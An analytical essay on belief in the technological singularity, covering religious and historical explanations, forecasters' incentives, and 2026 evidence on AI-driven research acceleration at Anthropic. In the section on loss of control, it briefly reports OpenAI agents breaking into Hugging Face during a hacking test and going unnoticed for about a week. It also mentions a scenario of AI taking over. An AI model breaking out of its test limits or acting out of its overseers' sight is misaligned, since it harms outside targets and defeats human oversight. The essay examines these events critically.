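People remain interested in the singularity despite missed predictions. Several scholars have tried to explain this by people's hopes or existing beliefs about history, though few of these scholars trained as historians or sociologists. The best-known explanation comes from Robert Geraci, who studies religion. He began reading roboticists' work for his doctoral thesis and was surprised to find them writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

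### A heaven for minds

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers feel alienated from the world, want a heavenly one to replace it, and expect people to receive purified bodies in order to live there. Geraci found all three in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Both wrote that the body learns slowly, forgets and dies, and both expected computers to offer a virtual world without these limits, which people would enter by copying their minds into machines. They also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Like the ancient writers, they thought the outcome was settled in advance, though by evolution rather than by God.

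Geraci also wanted to know whether people who built robots believed any of this. His book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online virtual world Second Life. He spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, which Moravec had left for a company that made warehouse robots. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls that Moravec declined to meet him, writing that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. Many people at the institute told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*. In a survey advertised on a robotics website, he found that 30% of hobbyists had read at least one book of this kind. Geraci reports these findings in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he accepts that most robotics research does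 not depend on promises of immortality.

Geraci argued that the singularity's promises matter because they win attention and money. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Singularity University opened at a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course. The university is good evidence for Geraci's claim because it used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. The nanotechnology money is weaker evidence because Geraci, who credited Kurzweil and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending, did not separate Kurzweil's influence from that of scientists and companies who wanted the money for more ordinary reasons. He even counted *IEEE Spectrum*'s hostile 2008 issue as a sign of the idea's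 importance because the editors had thought it worth debating, though by that standard almost any criticism would support him.

The likeness to religion might have a simpler cause. Anyone who describes an end to ageing and death will discuss some of the same subjects as a religion, whatever tradition they grew up in. Geraci's best answer is a comparison with Japan. Shinto priests there sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. Popular books about Japanese robots noted these connections but were not driven by hopes of salvation. This suggests that a country's religion affects what people expect of machines. But it is a single comparison, and Japan and the United States also differ in their industries and politics.

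Geraci's explanation fits some believers much better than others. Good and Solomonoff did not promise eternal life, and Yudkowsky came to expect destruction with no heaven afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala's test of the Maes–Garreau claim also did not show that hope of escaping death determines when people predict the singularity will happen.

A forecast's resemblance to religion does not make it false. Kurzweil made this defence in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he granted that his expectations resemble religious ones but said he had reached them by studying trends in technology. Studying ancient prophecy cannot show whether those trends support him. Geraci accepts this limit, since he says the promises shape public debate whether or not they are plausible.

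Religious motives do affect how much anyone should learn from the mere fact that a person believes. Suppose an enthusiast would predict a singularity with a probability of 90% if the evidence favoured one, and 80% if it did not. For a listener who starts at even odds, the prediction raises the chance only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The enthusiast's graphs, if they are accurate, are worth as much as anyone else's.

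### A disagreement about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of how technology has changed over history, and much less because they disagree about the machines. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak form. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everyone are both transformationalists, because both expect it to transform society.

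| Camp | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will certainly transform society (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) | It probably will, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead (the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | People can forecast it, but Kurzweil used the wrong curve (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

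The two weak forms can be very close, since one person may put the chance at 60% and another at 40%. The strong forms differ in kind, because a strong transformationalist is certain of an outcome while a strong skeptic distrusts forecasting altogether. Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini trace the transformationalist view of history to before computers existed. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on how quickly coal production doubled. He later extended it to thought itself and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no theory of intelligent machines, so people can believe that progress will become infinitely fast without having one.

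Fisher and Severini also argue that this belief persists among writers who avoid the word "singularity". Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments from trends and relied on expert surveys instead, but about 68% of the respondents to his survey with Vincent Müller came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularitarian ideas had already shaped the answers. They may be right, but Bostrom's conclusion that human-level AI was likely by mid-century would have been roughly the same if he had asked only the most-cited AI authors.

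According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view on AI's future has to answer three questions, and science cannot prove the answers.

Some skeptics think that intelligence depends on biology. Others point out that a machine can do very well on tasks with a clear goal and still fail to pick out what matters in an ordinary situation. Good's argument depends on what a machine can do, so it matters little to the argument whether something that is not alive can be intelligent, or whether people could tell. Searle's objection to thinking machines matters little to it for the same reason.

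**How far ahead can anyone forecast?** Kurzweil drew his curve from the Big Bang to the 2040s, partly with data that Modis had collected. Modis thought the same history was the lower half of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about when the curve would level off. Their dispute is hard to settle because of how an S-curve grows. If x is the present level, K the ceiling and r the growth rate at the start, then

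growth rate = r(1 − x/K)

When logistic growth has reached 1% of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Rough early data therefore show little sign of a ceiling, let alone its height. Modis had trouble estimating a ceiling even where a natural one exists. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

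Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, progress continues steadily, and if innovations grow faster, a singularity follows. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years. Researchers must therefore double their total effort every 13 years to keep progress steady.

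Bloom's result does not rule out an acceleration. Suppose AI doubled the world's research effort every two years. After 26 years, the effort would be 8,192 times as large and each unit a quarter as productive, so progress would be 2,048 times as fast. This example overstates the speedup if productivity falls because researchers have used up the easy ideas, since faster research would use them up sooner. But economists can measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, so evidence can help answer the third question more than Fisher and Severini allow.

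People's changes of mind also count against Fisher and Severini's explanation. Hinton, Hofstadter and AI researchers as a group all moved their predicted dates earlier after 2022, when AI systems had changed but the history of technology had not. Their explanation works better for the period before 2020, when there was less AI progress to observe. It also works better for Kurzweil than for Chalmers, whose argument for a singularity does not require technology in general to grow exponentially.

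### The charge of eugenic roots

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a much more hostile explanation in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through space, and rationalism refers to the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

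Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think racism, contempt for disabled people and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. As a result, they argue, the systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because engineers can work out how to test those for safety.

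Geraci traces Western transhumanism to the 1920s, when Huxley and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane hoped that science would save people from horrors like those of the First World War. He gives this account in an interview for Hunger for Wholeness, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*. It is compatible with the previous account, since someone can want to rescue humanity and also think that some people are worth more than others.

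The acronym TESCREAL has drawn criticism from the left as well as from the movements it names. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who appear in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), had argued in an earlier essay that the label treats very different philosophies as a single reactionary plot by Silicon Valley elites, and so encourages lazy scholarship. They would prefer a left-wing futurism that corrects the flaws in these philosophies. Hughes has a stake in the debate because he directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Geraci lists among transhumanist groups. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

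Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on a conspiracy. The movements they describe share many members, several of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through singularity circles. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. These links show that the movements influenced the companies, but not that they passed on eugenic attitudes. Showing that would require finding such attitudes more often among people building AGI than among similar engineers elsewhere. Gebru and Torres's history also leaves out part of the idea's origin, because Good's argument was about improving machines rather than people.

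### A subject fit for scholars?

Many researchers avoided the subject, and the computer scientist Amnon Eden, an editor of *Singularity Hypotheses*, spent years trying to change that. He organised sessions on the singularity at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Their main conclusion was that nobody had yet held a proper debate on the merits. Eden and his fellow editors therefore invited experts with opposing views to contribute to the book and printed short rebuttals after the essays.

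Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that many critics went beyond ordinary scientific disagreement and treated worries about AI as cultish nonsense that nobody should discuss. An American think tank called people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden blamed films for much of the confusion, because critics kept attacking the killer robots of *The Terminator* when most scholars of the subject feared indifferent machines rather than malevolent ones. People also used "singularity" for two opposite prospects, machines that replace humanity and technology that enhances it.

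Eden was defending a subject he had helped to establish, and he overstated how much experts agreed. He wrote that they largely agreed on when human-level AI would arrive, but individual researchers' estimates in the surveys differ by decades. No participant in his conference sessions thought people should ignore the risks of AI, but anyone who thought so had little reason to attend.

His account still helps explain why researchers were so guarded. A researcher can lose standing by discussing a subject that colleagues associate with killer robots from films, however careful the argument. A reporter for Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* asked roboticists about machines taking over. Four prominent ones declined to talk, and a fifth said privately that people in the field feared for their credibility. Legg had seen the same fear among AGI researchers.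 When researchers stay silent out of this fear, their silence is weak evidence of what they expect.

Researchers also had a shared reputation to protect. A person who makes an extravagant promise gets most of the attention, but if the promise fails, the whole field may lose funding, as happened in the AI winter. That gave researchers a reason to discourage one another from making bold claims, apart from any doubts they had about the claims.

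### Who gains from large promises?

A company founder faces almost the opposite incentives. Large promises attract talented staff and investors, who bear much of the cost if the promises fail. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the institute Gebru founded, mocks chief executives who say AGI will bring utopia any day now, and cites Sam Altman's reported price of seven trillion dollars.

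Let p be the chance that a promise comes true, G the speaker's gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. Making the promise pays on average if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a founder who promises a singularity gains nine units if it happens and loses one if it doesn't. The promise is worth making if the chance of a singularity is above 10%. An academic who would gain one unit or lose nine should make the same promise only if the chance is above 90%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people who both put the chance at 50% could say opposite things in public without either lying about the evidence.

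Warnings can be profitable too. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who claimed in 2023 that some people warning about AI were chief executives hoping for regulations that would shut out their competitors. Andreessen has an interest of his own, since he invests in AI companies. Fisher and Severini also return to Vinge's point about competition: if enough powerful people believe that somebody will inevitably build AGI, they will race to build it first and so help make that belief come true.

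Academics can also benefit from making bold claims, because they compete for grants. According to Geraci, the officials who ran two of the American government's technology programmes in the early 2000s were themselves enthusiastic about enhancing human abilities. But where universities regard very long views of history as unserious, scholars have had little to gain from testing Kurzweil's claims carefully. Fisher and Severini think this neglect is partly why the debate had little academic discipline.

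Some evidence can separate belief from self-interest. A forecast is more likely to be sincere if the speaker made it before having anything to gain. Legg settled on his date more than a decade before he co-founded DeepMind, so the company's need for money cannot explain it. Giving up or risking something is also evidence of sincerity. Hinton left his job at Google, and Kurzweil made a bet with Kapor, though the stake was small compared with the income from a best-selling book. Private records would be stronger evidence. If a company tells the public to expect AGI in two years but plans its hiring and buildings as if it will take twenty, its executives probably do not believe the public date.

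Separating self-interest from inside knowledge is the hardest task, because people in the leading laboratories have both shares and early access to new models. A confidential survey could compare former employees who kept their shares but lost their access with outside testers who have access but no shares. If the former employees expected AGI sooner, money would be the more likely cause, and if the testers did, the more likely cause would be what they had seen. Researchers would also have to ask both groups what they expected before they had shares or access, since people who already believe that AGI is close are more likely to seek such work.

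## What would show that the singularity has begun?

Some of the people with both shares and early access have said that the singularity has begun, or nearly begun. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, who by then had his own AI company, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quoted the two remarks together and doubted both in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

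An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get out. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at the moment of crossing. Applied to AI, the phrase means that people can no longer turn back, and it implies that they would not have noticed passing that point, which makes the claim hard to test.

Altman's remark opens "The Gentle Singularity", an essay he published on 10 June 2025. The rest is less dramatic. He wrote that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that AI was already speeding up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. Vinge thought nobody could describe life after the singularity,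 so Altman was using Vinge's image for a future closer to Kurzweil's. The word "larval" also implies that AI that helps programmers will develop into AI that replaces them, which has yet to be shown.

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of the "foothills" of the singularity. Altman had put the decisive moment in the past, but Hassabis's metaphor suggests that it is still ahead and that people can still turn back.

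### The old definitions as tests

Good's argument contains two tests. The first is whether a machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. The second is whether improvements in AI produce further improvements at least as large. Machines that are excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else could meet the second test before any machine meets the first.

Kurzweil's test is the easiest to apply. He dated the singularity to the year when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The Nvidia graphics card that roughly bore out Moravec's forecast does about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The shortfall is

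10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹³) = 2 × 10¹²

or about 41 doublings. To make them up by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double every six months. By this test the singularity has not begun, but the test would give the same answer if a superintelligence were already running on today's chips.

Vinge's version is harder to test, because it concerns what people can predict and control. One could ask good forecasters every January for ranges that they are 80% sure will contain the year's results on twenty measures of science, AI and the economy. About sixteen results should fall inside the ranges. If only five did in a single year, that would show only that the forecasters had been overconfident. If the number stayed that low for years, even as forecasters widened their ranges, people would have lost the ability to predict what was coming.

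"Loss of control" also needs a definition. In November 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, one reader asked what would follow if people had lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others use it for a gradual loss of influence.

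On a plain reading, people lose control when they can no longer stop a system they want to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation that August. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. It was a serious failure that the agents escaped their limits without anyone noticing, but people could still act once they knew.

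### What counts as improving oneself

Klainerman distinguished between several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it never changed the way it learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own coding software and keeps the changes that do well on programming tests. Some of those changes make it better at the next round of editing. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that engineers use to train the language model inside it. Klainerman accepted that such systems improve parts of their own machinery, but did not accept that they are close to a self-sustaining acceleration.

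He compared the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components, but reactions that succeed separately can fail in the same flask. In one experiment he cites, adding a single extra compound sharply cut the yield of the fatty molecules the chemists wanted. The warning is fair, since combining an AI that writes good code with one that proposes good experiments does not automatically produce a working research laboratory. But engineers can keep people involved wherever the parts fail to work together, and progress could still speed up from year to year as fewer people are needed.

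Klainerman also questioned whether AI can produce new ideas. People give AI systems their objectives, such as predicting the next word, and he asked what objective could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. In mathematics, he contrasted Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why and changed algebra by doing so. Klainerman thinks AI may become very good at Abel's kind of work without ever doing Galois's.

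The argument about objectives would also imply that humans could not have discovered general relativity, because evolution selected them for leaving descendants. A simple objective can produce abilities that it doesn't specify. Klainerman's prediction doesn't depend on this argument, and people can test it. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas.

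### When one gain pays for the next

Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up AI research by s%, and that it also leaves the next improvements h% harder to find, because researchers have used up some of the easier ones. The first improvement then pays for a further one of r%, where

r = s ÷ h

With s = 0.5 and h = 1, a gain of 1% leads to another of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, with the total approaching 2%. With s = 1.2, each gain leads to a larger one. This r is the ratio in the sum for Yudkowsky's seed AI, and an intelligence explosion requires it to reach 1 and not fall back below it.

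A value below 1 can still matter a great deal. Laboratories buy more chips and hire more people every year, and each of these outside gains starts its own chain of smaller ones. In the long run progress settles at

1 ÷ (1 − r)

times the pace that the outside gains would produce alone. That is twice the pace for r = 0.5, four times for r = 0.75 and ten times for r = 0.9. At r = 1 there is no settled pace. A laboratory could therefore work twice as fast for years because of AI without any explosion, and it would slow down if the money for chips ran out.

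The value of r can also change. It rises if AI takes over tasks that used to hold researchers up, and falls if good ideas become scarcer faster than before. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced an economic model for METR that addresses the same question of whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

### Evidence up to September 2026

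Progress in AI can speed up for reasons other than feedback. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity on a specific date), to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People devised that technique, so the acceleration is not in itself evidence that AI was improving AI.

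Anthropic's Mythos Preview raised the same difficulty that spring. It scored far above the trend of the company's earlier models, but Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cited leaked information that it belonged to a new, larger class. If a bigger training run explained the jump, progress might slow again with later models.

Evidence about productivity is more direct but easy to misread. Anthropic suggested that its technical staff were about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It describes that as very unlikely.

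In May, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their speed. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but afterwards believed they had been about 20% faster.

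Counting code avoids that problem and creates another. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, and called this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. If an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and now does that half eight times faster, the same day's work takes

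0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 of a day

The engineer is then about 1.8 times as productive, not eight times. People can also change how they work to take advantage of code that is easier to produce. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implied that each researcher was more than twice as productive.

In September, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude was leading. It estimated under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, though under human supervision. This measure is more relevant to Good's argument than lines of code are. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress. The commentator Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by the middle of 2027 and that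 nearly all of it would be automated by the end of that year. The early trend is weak evidence of when the last tasks will be automated, because they may be the hardest to hand over.

Anthropic also estimated how much its overall pace had increased. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in the one for its smaller Haiku model. Nobody outside the company had checked either figure.

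### METR inside Anthropic

METR then looked much more closely, with staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in about as much work as two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, staff numbers, and the company's own analyses. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

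METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team still disagreed internally. It had initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing.

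The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's version, the AECI, is modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as steeply after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure exceeded Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that the company had not released. There were three of these, and the last finished training in September or October.

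The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index consists of tasks that a program can mark, such as coding problems with a right answer, and METR did not know how well the result applied to less clearly defined work. It acknowledged that Anthropic might have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates still seemed to be rising, and the index had sometimes understated what new models could do in practice.

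METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had played a large part at the start. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

A pace of 2 instead of 1.2 is a factor of 1.67, which the feedback formula gives for a settled process with r = 0.4. Even if the true pace were 3 and AI accounted for all of the speedup, r would need to be only 0.67. The estimates therefore do not show that AI research at Anthropic had become self-sustaining. They do not rule it out either, because the pace may not have settled, and an explosion would also pass through 2.

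Researchers' accounts to METR suggest that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant, not from AI replacing them, although some signs suggested that AI would soon contribute more by itself. One researcher said that people found promising directions because they could try ten ideas with Claude and see which worked. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

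METR also looked for anything likely to halt further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of ideas, data or computing, and found nothing significant. It was not confident of this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The full version METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR could publish its conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence, but it conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

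Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the omitted details were commercially sensitive and would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean that outsiders will see less of the evidence for an intelligence explosion as that evidence gets stronger. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had expected this.

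Mother Jones reports two further worries about METR's independence. One author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for any access to the company. Some of its findings were nonetheless inconvenient for Anthropic. In a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

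One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before then, the company plans to make its models much harder to steal and start monitoring its own AI development. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, compares this with the 1.97 that METR got from the private figures, which made the statement only just true. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since declared in papers for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly on the basis of what it expects from its next models.

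### How solid is the doubling?

The philosopher Toby Ord read the same test scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and a bigger run usually brings a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. That is true, but readers can't check the unpublished evidence, and Ord's figure remains a reasonable reading of the scores.

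METR's own comparison with models from other developers used a different method and also gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests. The choice of index also matters. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long independent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index, because skill at coding and long independent tasks is more useful for starting a feedback loop. But a company that works hardest on coding will also appear to improve fastest on an index with many coding tasks.

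Data from a second laboratory would be a better check, and OpenAI published some later in November. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's report as richer in data than METR's and much more modest. On a measure similar to the AECI, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, even though many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If capable AI assistants doubled the pace wherever researchers used them, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. The loop also depends on heavy spending, so it could weaken if investors lost patience, however good the models were.

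Taken together, the public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely and a doubling possible. It is weaker for the industry as a whole.

### What the doubling would lead to

Rodriguez imagined the pace climbing further, so that two years of progress took a year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The pace could also change in other ways. The table starts from METR's estimate and shows how many months each further "two years of progress" would take under three assumptions.

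| Round | Pace doubles each round | Pace rises by 1 each round | Each rise is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Total months | 23 | 35 | 47 |

If the pace doubles with each round, any number of rounds fits into two years, which is Good's intelligence explosion. If it rises by 1 each round, progress speeds up forever but never becomes infinitely fast. If each rise is half the last, the pace levels off at three times the old one. The first year is the same in all three cases, so METR's report does not distinguish between them. A second measurement in the autumn of 2027 might, because under the first assumption the pace would by then be far above anything in the third column.

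### The forecasts of November 2026

Many forecasters still revised their forecasts quickly. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, describes AI taking over its own development and then the world. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR reported about a 4% chance, and it was five months ahead of the scenario. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," he wrote. His colleague Lifland had expected an AI able to take over AI research in about 2030, and now said 2027. Their group's estimates of the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

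Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He called for a pause until researchers had done much better on safety and security. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what a trend implies if nothing interrupts it. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 that year, said he had been seriously wrong and moved towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

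These revisions are not independent. The forecasters know each other's work, Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR's report was the largest single influence on Kokotajlo's group. If the report overstates the acceleration, the forecasters are likely to be wrong together. The blogger thezvi, who expects great danger himself, worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He put the chance of AI taking over AI research that year somewhat below 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that METR had less to sell than the companies did.

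The missed forecasts slightly support Vinge's idea that people would lose the ability to foresee events. But so far they are ordinary forecasting errors, since the forecasters misjudged how fast a familiar index would rise and corrected their numbers within days.

Klainerman is sceptical that AGI is near, despite a run of AI-generated work on famous mathematical problems. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that they fail on problems too unlike their training data. It would count against both men if these systems began to produce the new ideas that AI research needs. Accelerating progress on well-specified tests does not refute either of them, since both expect such systems to do well on the tasks that people train them for.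 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed a September call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the field down, but a person can reject a slowdown whether or not he thinks an intelligence explosion is near.

In the table, "undecidable" means that the public evidence of November 2026 fits both answers.

| Test | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people to improve AI (Altman's "larval" stage) | Met | Anthropic and OpenAI both report valuable help |
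| Two years of progress in one (Anthropic's line) | Met, by the company's own account | METR estimates 1.9 on test scores, but Ord reads them as 1.4 |
| AI improves itself without people (Klainerman) | Unmet | People still direct the research at Anthropic |
| Each gain in AI produces a larger one (Good's explosion) | Undecidable | A doubled pace fits r = 0.4 as well as the start of an explosion |
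| A machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity (Good) | Unmet | The superhuman results are in particular fields, such as mathematics |
| Informed people can no longer predict events (Vinge) | Undecidable | Forecasters missed the pace, but there is no long record of failure |
| People can no longer stop the systems (Vinge) | Unmet | OpenAI moved to contain its agents after the Hugging Face attack |
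| There is no way back (Musk's and Altman's "event horizon") | Undecidable | Nobody has said what would show it |
| $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second (Kurzweil) | Unmet | Computers fall short by a factor of about two trillion |
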